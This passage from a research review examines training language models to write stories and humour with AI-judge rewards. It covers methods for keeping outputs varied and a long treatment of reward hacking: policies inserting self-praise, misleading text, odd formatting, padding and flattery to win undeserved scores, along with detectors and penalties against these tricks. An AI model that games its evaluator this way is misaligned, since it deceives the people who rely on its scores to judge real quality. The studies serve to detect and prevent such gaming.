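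The printed examples suggest that Diversified DPO can also produce stories that stray from the prompt. For a prompt about a trembling new king and the person who loves him, all four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt, three in a king or royal heir and one in a newly promoted manager. Diversified DPO's stories were about a president who could not bring himself to kill, a young bear prince, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The story about the child has little obvious connection to the prompt.

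Quality fell more clearly when the data contained at most four stories per prompt, because too many pairs then had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed the problem but reduced variety somewhat. Chung and colleagues also tried PPO, but their pilot runs with this data did not work well.

**Answers from the pretrained model.** A reward for being different can only help with answers that the policy still produces. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, describe a post-trained Qwen3-4B that had to invent a monster for a game set underground. In ten attempts it invented ten translucent child spirits with nearly the same history. Their method, REDIPO, gets the missing ideas from the pretrained version of the same model:

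1. The pretrained model and the post-trained model each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The post-trained model rewrites the pretrained model's answers in its own style, keeping their subject.
3. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the post-trained model's average.
4. The method pairs answers with similar reward scores and labels the one that is less like any other answer as preferred.
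5. The post-trained model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

The AI judge here only filters the data, and the reward model only sets limits on quality, so this is not d-RLAIF either. The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | After ordinary DPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
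| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |

REDIPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, recovering 55% to 72% of what post-training had removed. These gains depended on how the pairs were chosen. When the researchers paired OLMo's answers at random, the count reached only 5.76.

The declines in helpfulness were small but uneven. Qwen's score on MTBench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, and Llama's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 74% to 68%. Most other helpfulness scores hardly changed, and all three models became slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests.

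However, the count of distinct answers includes poor ones, and the paired answers were less closely matched in quality than the method's description suggests. Their rewards could differ by up to 6 points. If the reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, as most do, a 6-point difference means a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer 99.8% of the time. Some pairs may therefore have taught the model to prefer a clearly worse answer because it was unusual.

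Samuel and colleagues also compared REDIPO with diversified DPO on Qwen3-4B, using prompts from the Reddit data. Diversified DPO produced more distinct answers (6.83, compared with 5.88 for REDIPO), but it had a lower MTBench score (5.29 compared with 7.38) and complied with more harmful requests (30% compared with 7.5%). Much of this difference probably comes from the data, since diversified DPO used stories by Reddit users for training, while REDIPO used answers in the assistant's own style. These drawbacks might be acceptable in a model used only to write stories, but they are too large for a general assistant.

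SFT can also preserve more variety with a different loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM, one of the alternatives they tested, is equivalent to ordinary SFT on a sharpened copy of the policy's probabilities. Training fits the sharpened copy to the teacher, so the policy's own probabilities stay more even than the teacher's. For example, if one token decided which story to tell, and the teacher told three stories 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a policy trained to the optimum with a sharpening parameter of 0.5 would tell them 42%, 32% and 26% of the time.

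At that optimum, GEM would only raise the sampling temperature of an ordinary SFT model. Any further benefit depends on stopping training before it reaches the optimum, as SFT runs normally do. Klypa and Cherednichenko also report that TOFU, their extension of GEM, kept answer quality competitive with standard SFT. TOFU needs no judge and no extra samples, so it is an easy way to improve the SFT baseline in any comparison with d-RLAIF.

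## Experiments with judges whose flaws are known

When the reward rises in a d-RLAIF run, the stories may be getting better, or the policy may be producing more of something the judge overrates. To distinguish these cases, several research groups have built artificial setups where they choose the judge's errors or keep a second score that the policy never trains on.

### A second score, hidden from the policy

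The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied trained reward models. Human labels were too expensive to serve as the measure of true quality, so the researchers used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then train a policy on a small model's scores while tracking the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

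Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the output's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays level or falls. Suppose a policy's doctor stories develop like this:

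| Training step | True quality | Bias | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

A developer who sees only the last column would keep the model from step 400, even though the model from step 200 would score highest on a hidden measure of true quality.

*Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, works out the effect of random errors on GRPO with a pass-or-fail judge. The average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad outputs by

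$$\frac{1 - \delta_{\mathrm{FN}} - \delta_{\mathrm{FP}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the share of good outputs that the judge fails, $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the share of bad outputs that it passes, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the stories are good, a perfect judge produces a difference of 2. A judge that fails 20% of the good stories and passes 30% of the bad ones produces a difference of about 1, so the policy still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. If the two error rates add up to 1, the policy learns nothing, and if they add up to more, it learns to write worse stories.

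This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random among good stories and random among bad ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the errors of model-based judges are neither uniform nor independent. If a judge passes every story that ends with a moral, a policy can get every story passed by always adding one, and training no longer improves its stories.

### Judges that reason before they score

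Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 judges on scores from gpt-oss-120b, which they also used as the hidden reference. They trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) on about 117,000 instructions and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' answers to 1,000 other instructions.

Judges that did not reason before giving a score led to severe reward hacking in all three policies. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters.

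With judges that had learned to reason at length, the reference's scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and much faster after that. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the reference on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference | Policies' scores from the reference |
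|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, learned to reason without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, trained on the reference's medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the two judges below |
| 4B, trained on the reference's long reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
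| 8B, trained on the reference's long reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |

A judge's agreement with the reference on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform in training. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only training with the 4B judge produced policies that the reference rated highly. The 4B judge worked better because it had access to the reference's own reasoning.

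The high scores were undeserved. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. They found that the outputs no longer did what the user had asked, and instead relied on text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the answer. The judge's instructions already warned about outputs written to win a high score. The researchers reworded the instructions several times to target this behavior, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

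The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons. This placed the Llama policy above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts.

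In this experiment the hidden score was wrong, because the reference is a language model and can share the training judge's weaknesses. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference's reasoning, so they probably picked up some of its weaknesses. A second model's score can reveal only the errors that the two models don't share. A person who read a few outputs would have seen the problem immediately, which is a good reason to distrust any creative-writing result based only on a model's judgment.

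### Planting one bias at a time

Wang and colleagues controlled the bias themselves. In their test system, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and another checks only whether the answer has a particular feature. The reward is

$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is usually 0.5. If the planted bias favors self-praise, a mediocre story with a clean score of 0.5 that also praises itself earns 1.0. An excellent story with a clean score of 0.9 and no self-praise earns only 0.9.

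The researchers planted one of four biases in each run: a preference for certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a collection of instructions with explicit requirements). Qwen3.5-27B served as both the biased and the clean judge. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the biased reward had clearly separated from the clean one and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because both criteria depend on the choice of threshold, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

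The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. The table shows HealthBench test scores for the HealthBench runs and scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the VerInstruct runs.

| Dataset and planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score | Score after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
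| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Both self-praise runs ended well below the untrained model, which scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. The HealthBench run also lowered the score on WritingBench, a general writing test, from 4.5 to 3.3, while clean training lowered it only to 4.1. On Arena-Hard, however, the VerInstruct run with self-praise scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard gives higher scores to some of the same features as the training judge.

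**What makes a bias easy to find.** The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer has the planted feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.54. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. This is probably because training for quality also makes a feature more common when it tends to accompany good answers, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it.

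There were only six runs, and the ratio varies with the number of steps measured. For the layout bias, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. How often the policy already produces a feature may matter just as much. Hacking did not occur in two settings, a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare in each for the policy to discover it in time.

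Once the policy has found a feature the judge favors, its use grows faster if the feature is easy to write. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favored words in 100% of trials, the tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%. The layout also spread most slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, and changing α to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference. In the HealthBench run with favored words, the words went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. A larger bonus did make the growth start earlier in that setting, at step 70 with α = 1.0 compared with step 133 with α = 0.3.

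A judge's natural biases are harder to study than planted ones. Each planted feature is either present or absent, has a fixed value and is simple enough for a program to count. A preference for ornate prose varies in degree, mixes with the judge's preferences for other features, such as length and familiar wording, and overlaps with what readers enjoy. A run may therefore have no clear onset. The clean score also comes from a model that has biases. Two of the researchers rescored answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

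### Finding the onset in training logs

A developer usually has no clean score, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total rewards that a normal run records at each step to identify when the exploitation began. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what the policy has begun to exploit, counts how often the exploit appears and then narrows the search to the steps where it became common.

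The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its onset dates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the layout run, where the onset was gradual and the date depended heavily on the thresholds. Each analysis cost about five cents. General coding agents given the same files also found the hacking, but usually dated its onset less accurately. Two simpler monitors missed three of the six runs. They looked at a few samples from each of 16 steps in isolation, which makes it hard to see a habit that spreads gradually.

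All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. This matters for stories because their style also changes when a policy improves.

### Stronger judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better judge helps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b checking the answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the hidden reference. On the untrained model's answers to medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%.

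Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly counted as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

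Accurate checking was not enough to ensure better answers, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or checking that a claim was true.

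This imbalance would be hard to avoid in fiction. A rubric for the doctor story can require a twist, a physical detail and a line of dialogue, but nobody can list every way a story can be tedious. Without rubrics, the panel's rating of overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after medical training with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.95 with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. No human raters compared the answers, so these figures depend on the panel's preferences.

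Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. While the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria, this probability rises towards the one it assigns with the rubric. In all four main runs, the two probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal can indicate when to stop training, but it can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

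### Penalties during training

Liu and colleagues trained a policy against their 14B non-reasoning judge at four KL penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the judge at all four.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest a different penalty. If real quality changes smoothly, two almost identical answers should deserve almost identical scores, so a sharp peak in the reward probably marks an error by the judge. Their method steers training away from such peaks by maximizing

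$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \rVert^2$$

The second term measures how steeply the average reward changes when the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. Applying it requires computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small step in the direction of the first gradient. In one experiment this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to sample the answers.

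The table shows results for two kinds of task. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward came from a model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 nano also judged the test responses. For school mathematics, a small AI judge gave the reward directly, and a rule checked the final answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5 | AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B model | Mathematics accuracy, 1.5B model |
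|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The mathematics result is more convincing because the rule can't share the judge's errors. Without a penalty, the policy almost stopped solving problems. It misled the judge with odd formatting, even though the judge had the correct answers. The gradient penalty recovered most of the 72.9% the model reached when trained on the rule itself.

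The KL penalty clearly helped here, although it had failed in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, possibly because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty. Another possible reason is that they stopped each AlpacaFarm run early, since a penalty that only delays hacking can look very effective in a short run.

Both assumptions behind the gradient penalty are doubtful for creative writing. Quality doesn't always change smoothly, because one wrong word can ruin a joke. The judge's errors may also form a broad plateau instead of a sharp peak, as when a judge overrates every kind of ornate story. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could make reward hacking worse on such a plateau, though they did not see this happen.

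### Auditing a judge before training

Developers can also look for a judge's flaws in advance, but a list of flaws doesn't show which one a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict this by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a given pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected rate of undeserved rewards.

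A training step with 256 outputs will contain about 10 examples of a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time. If the judge accepts 60% of them, the pattern earns about six rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.3% of the time earns about 0.7 rewards per step. The policy will therefore probably learn to exploit the first pattern, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

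The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy and seven AI judges. They studied 14 answer patterns with no mathematical content, such as a bare claim to be correct. The untrained policy almost never wrote these patterns, so the researchers added them to its SFT data in different amounts. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the judge's highest error rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

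Six further runs were a harder test because each had two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the two simpler measures made opposite predictions. Exposure was right every time, but it predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. In several runs, a second pattern took over later because the judge accepted it more often. The model exploited flaws only on hard problems, where passes are rare and GRPO therefore gives each one a large advantage.

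The same audit for stories would need a substitute for the rate of wrong acceptances. A developer could add a stock ending or ornate description to stories that readers have already rated, and measure how much the judge's score rises when the readers' ratings do not. The other measurement is easier because it only requires counting these features in the starting policy's stories. They are likely to be common there, unlike the empty answers in the mathematics experiment, so the policy would need little exploration to exploit a judge that rewards them.

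The choice of SFT data affects this risk. When Lyu and colleagues left the patterns out of the SFT data in control runs, the policy exploited none of them in 300 steps, even though the judge was the most vulnerable of their four main ones. In the matching runs that included the patterns, the policy exploited one every time. Therefore, if a developer fine-tunes on stories full of sentimental endings before starting d-RLAIF, and the judge favors such endings, the policy will have many early chances to be rewarded for them.

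## Reports from training on humour, fiction and other writing

Unlike researchers who plant a bias in a judge, developers who train a model to be funny or to write good fiction don't know what bias to look for. Many of them can only use another model's scores to tell whether the writing has improved.

### Teaching a model to be funny

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to train a model to be good-humored in ordinary conversation. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, talked to another model about an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. At scheduled points the partner teased it, complained, joked or pointed out something odd. The policy's instructions were to reply naturally in one or two sentences and didn't mention humor.

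A third model, GLM-4.5-Air, served as the audience. It continued the conversation as the other speaker, and the policy earned more when the audience model gave a higher probability to a response beginning with laughter. Larson calls this part of the reward "taste". It is 0 when the probability is below about one in 100 million, 1 when laughter is certain, and rises with the logarithm of the probability in between. The rest of the reward favored replies that stayed on topic and penalized repetition and bad formatting. To evaluate a whole conversation, Larson combined these qualities into one score:

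$$C = F\,(1-S)\,(1+0.5\,T)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, $S$ measures how much the policy repeats itself, $T$ is the average taste score, and $B$ is 1 if every reply passes the format checks and 0 otherwise.

Larson then tried to fool the audience model. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by almost 600. Laughter from the other speaker also worked, raising the policy's taste score by about 0.10 on the following turns even when the policy's words were unchanged. Larson then removed both speakers' laughter from the audience model's copy of the conversation. This blocked "lol" and seven similar additions almost completely, but "xD" and three emoji still raised the score. Larson devised these tricks as tests, and the policy did not learn them. In roughly 150,000 replies, none of the four unblocked symbols appeared more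 than 15 times per 16,000.

Larson had earlier tried a more direct reward for surprise, which accepted replies that were far from the expected continuation but close to a predicted twist. In a test, it accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order. A fluency check caught the scrambled replies but also rejected some witty ones, so Larson dropped the idea.

Three training runs of 200 steps each followed. In the second, Larson doubled the weight on taste to 0.6, but the taste score rose by only 0.0032, and by almost nothing after rescoring without the laughter cues. The third run used the repaired audience score and trained more parameters. Over 1,000 new conversations, the combined score rose by 0.0903, and the number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110. The taste score rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had registered before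 the run. Two repeats of the evaluation gave increases of 0.0148 and 0.0086.

If the taste gain was even across conversations, it accounts for at most 0.005 of the 0.0903. The policy therefore mostly learned to stay on topic, avoid repetition and keep to the format. The taste gain is also hard to interpret because the audience model almost always gave laughter a very low probability. In the first run, its typical probability of opening with laughter was below one in a million, and a gain of 0.0092 raises such a probability by about 18%.

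No human rated the trained model's replies, so nobody knows whether they were funnier. Another humor scorer, which Larson had trained on people's ratings of cartoon captions, tended to rank replies in the opposite order to the audience model.

For the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on highly rated entries to *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest and then continued training with GRPO. Lange compared several rewards, including the scores of a reward model fitted to people's ratings of captions, a measure that balances surprise against relevance, and a combination of the two. In a human study, 46 participants each ranked three captions for 20 cartoons, one by a person, one by the SFT model and one by the GRPO model. They strongly preferred the human captions and did not rate the GRPO captions above the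 SFT ones.

At a low learning rate, GRPO barely changed the model, and more than two-thirds of its captions were identical to the SFT model's. At higher rates the reward rose, but the policy eventually gave the same caption for all 44 validation cartoons, in some runs just "sorry". Lange tried to repair the reward model by adding such text to its training data with a score of zero. It still scored a string of repeated "sorry" above real captions, and its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%. The reward model was trained on human ratings, so human labels alone don't prevent this kind of collapse. Ajayi and Mitra likewise found little or no gain from further training after SFT on jokes.

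### Successes and who judged them

The clearest reported success against an SFT baseline is on a much easier task, writing Chinese greetings. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* trained Qwen2.5 7B to do this with rewards from an AI judge, which gave 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The researchers developed the judge's instructions through a contest in which one model wrote bad greetings that looked good and another learned to detect them. They then used labeled examples to correct the detector's mistakes. On 2,000 greetings sorted by how often people had clicked on and copied them, the judge passed 97.7% of the popular ones and, by calculation, about 27% of the unpopular ones.

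The table shows the share of greetings that trained human evaluators passed.

| Training | Common occasions, such as New Year | Other occasions, such as a new car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| SFT | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge, no SFT | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The judge-trained policy beat SFT by 5 to 6 points, but SFT alone had gained more than 32 points over the untrained model. Reinforcement learning with the reward model did not converge unless SFT came first. For common occasions, the judge-trained policy had what the paper calls an "excellence rate" of 92.4% to 96.6% across three evaluations, and the highest figure came from the judge that had trained it. A greeting needed only a weighted average of 2 on a scale from 1 to 3 to count as excellent. The evaluators' creativity ratings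 averaged 2.65 for the judge-trained policy and 2.37 for SFT, which is better evidence that the greetings became more inventive.

For longer fiction, Li and colleagues still report the strongest human-rated result. Their policy beat its SFT starting point by 72.4% to 17.5%, and beat a policy trained with ordinary GRPO and a conventional reward model by 66.8% to 20.9%. If ties are set aside and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these results imply that the GRPO policy with the conventional reward model would beat the SFT model only about 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone therefore probably contributed little, and most of the gain depended on the better judge and on how Li and colleagues weighted its judgements. They gave extra weight to confident errors and uncertain successes, and annotators preferred the resulting stories to those of an unweighted version 58.9% of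 the time.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, dealt with a different problem, which is that a well-written text may ignore what the user asked for. A reward model trained on 200,000 human-labeled pairs scored the writing, and Qwen2.5-72B, working from a prompt, checked whether the text met every explicit requirement. Any text that failed the check lost enough reward to put it below its group's average. With $n$ texts in a group, $k$ of which fail, the penalty must be at least

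$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the failing texts and $\gamma$ is the required distance below the average. Suppose four doctor stories score 8.3, 7.7, 7.1 and 6.9, and the best one has three sentences although the user asked for two. With γ = 1, the penalty is 2.4, so that story's reward drops to 5.9 and the group's average to 6.9. The story with 7.1 was below average before and is now above it, so the policy learns from a weaker story that follows the instructions.

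The next table compares rewards for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 graded WritingBench, and ComplexBench tests instructions with several requirements.

| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% |

The text of the paper gives the writing-only policy 6.35 on WritingBench, not 7.05, so the benefit of that reward is uncertain. Human evaluators compared outputs for 200 prompts, with ties allowed, and preferred RLMR to the writing-only policy 45.5% of the time and to the policy trained on the average 33.5% of the time. The abstract reports an expert win rate of 72.75%, well above both figures. Liao and colleagues had no SFT baseline, so their results can inform the design of a reward but don't show whether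 training on one works better than SFT.

*POLARIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write long stories, using a judge and a structured rubric. The model ranked above every open-weight model on one of the creative-writing tests in EQ-Bench, which is graded by a model. The paper describes a problem particular to open-ended work: the policy's stories can receive increasingly similar scores as training goes on, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. It addresses this by adding human-written reference stories to the training alongside the policy's own. This makes POLARIS another hybrid, in which human examples set a standard that the policy's samples don't reach.

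### Length

Padding is the most common failure in these reports. When Liao and colleagues rewarded only writing quality, the average output grew to more than 1,400 tokens. The resulting policy earned the highest writing reward but became worse at following instructions. *HARPO* (2026), a paper on writing that is both creative and factual, also reports that outputs grew throughout training when the reward covered only writing.

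*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes padded stories of over 2,000 words that stage repeated confrontations without advancing the plot, or that continue through several epilogues after their natural ending. The paper's method adds written descriptions of such faults during training and penalizes stories that match them. It added at least three separate penalties for excessive length, which suggests that one was not enough.

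Simple rules about length have side effects. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) added a length-based reward to stop a policy from rambling, but the policy then exploited the judge in other ways. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses a model to review new rubric criteria and instructs it to reject any that reward or penalize length, unless the user specified a length. This stops a rubric from encouraging long stories, but also from penalizing padding. Models can also write too little. *POLARIS* adjusts its scores for length because some models, including Gemma 4 31B, maintained their quality only by writing progressively shorter stories.

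### Flattery and self-praise

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* trained a policy to continue conversations as a person would, with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The policy became excessively polite, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said and asked needless questions. Sometimes it repeated recent lines word for word, or offered several possible replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but training with that judge would have cost too much.

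A policy's output can also include arguments for a high score. A comment on *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described an experiment in which the judge rewarded jokes for being unfunny. One model produced a riddle about a coffee bean, followed by lines of gibberish and an explanation that the joke was unfunny because of its predictable structure and stale punchline, although it had neither. OpenAI's o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. Self-praise was also the most damaging exploit in the planted-bias experiments of Wang and colleagues. A developer could remove such commentary before scoring, much as Larson removed laughter, but no report here describes a test of this.

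### Stock style

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case in a released product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from an AI judge, but a judge that scored playful metaphors highly could have the same effect.

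The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers without that personality, although the reward never applied to them. OpenAI suspects that SFT helped the habit spread, because the company had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, and many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data contained goblins or gremlins. SFT can therefore preserve a habit that reinforcement learning started, even after developers remove the reward.

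OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins. A single mention of a goblin is harmless, so a judge that scores each answer separately is unlikely to lower the score for it. Measuring variety across many outputs could have revealed the habit earlier.

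Stock style can affect whole exchanges as well as single words. One of the evolving penalties is for dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles, with lines such as "I want to die" and "You are dead".

### Gains only on what is easy to score

In Larson's final run, the model improved far more at staying on topic and avoiding repetition than at humor. Similarly, in *RLMR*, rewarding only explicit requirements raised the ComplexBench score by 9 points but made the writing worse. The policy gets a much clearer signal about a broken word limit than about weak style.

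Efforts to make rubrics objective can add to the problem. The instructions for reviewing criteria in *EvoRubric* exclude "beautiful prose" and "captivating style" as too subjective to measure. This makes the scores more consistent, but a rubric without any such criterion does not reward the policy for writing beautifully. A competent plot summary may meet the remaining criteria for a short story as well as the story itself would.

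*HARPO* shows that a quality can get worse when the reward leaves it out. Training on writing alone raised the model's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 16.95% to 43.35%, but its hallucination rate on a separate test rose from 7.34% to 24.31%. The paper's remedy is to train for both qualities in stages. Training for faithfulness first and creativity second gave a writing score of 34.30% and a hallucination rate of 9.64%, which kept about two-thirds of the gain in writing and avoided most of the rise in hallucination. The paper favours the reverse order, which gives a lower hallucination rate but also a lower writing score. For pure fiction, where inventing things is the point, a developer might choose differently.

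### One judge's taste in place of many readers'

The LessWrong post describes a simple example of d-RLAIF, in which Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. When the scoring prompt asked only how funny a joke was, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The author then added a rubric that rewarded originality, and Qwen switched to absurd jokes with "bonus jokes" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one of these, about a tiny alien spaceship, 7 out of 10 for originality and 6 for humor, but the author disagreed with those scores. A third prompt asked GPT-4.1 to score humor again while considering originality, and the winners included a joke about a timeshare in hell.

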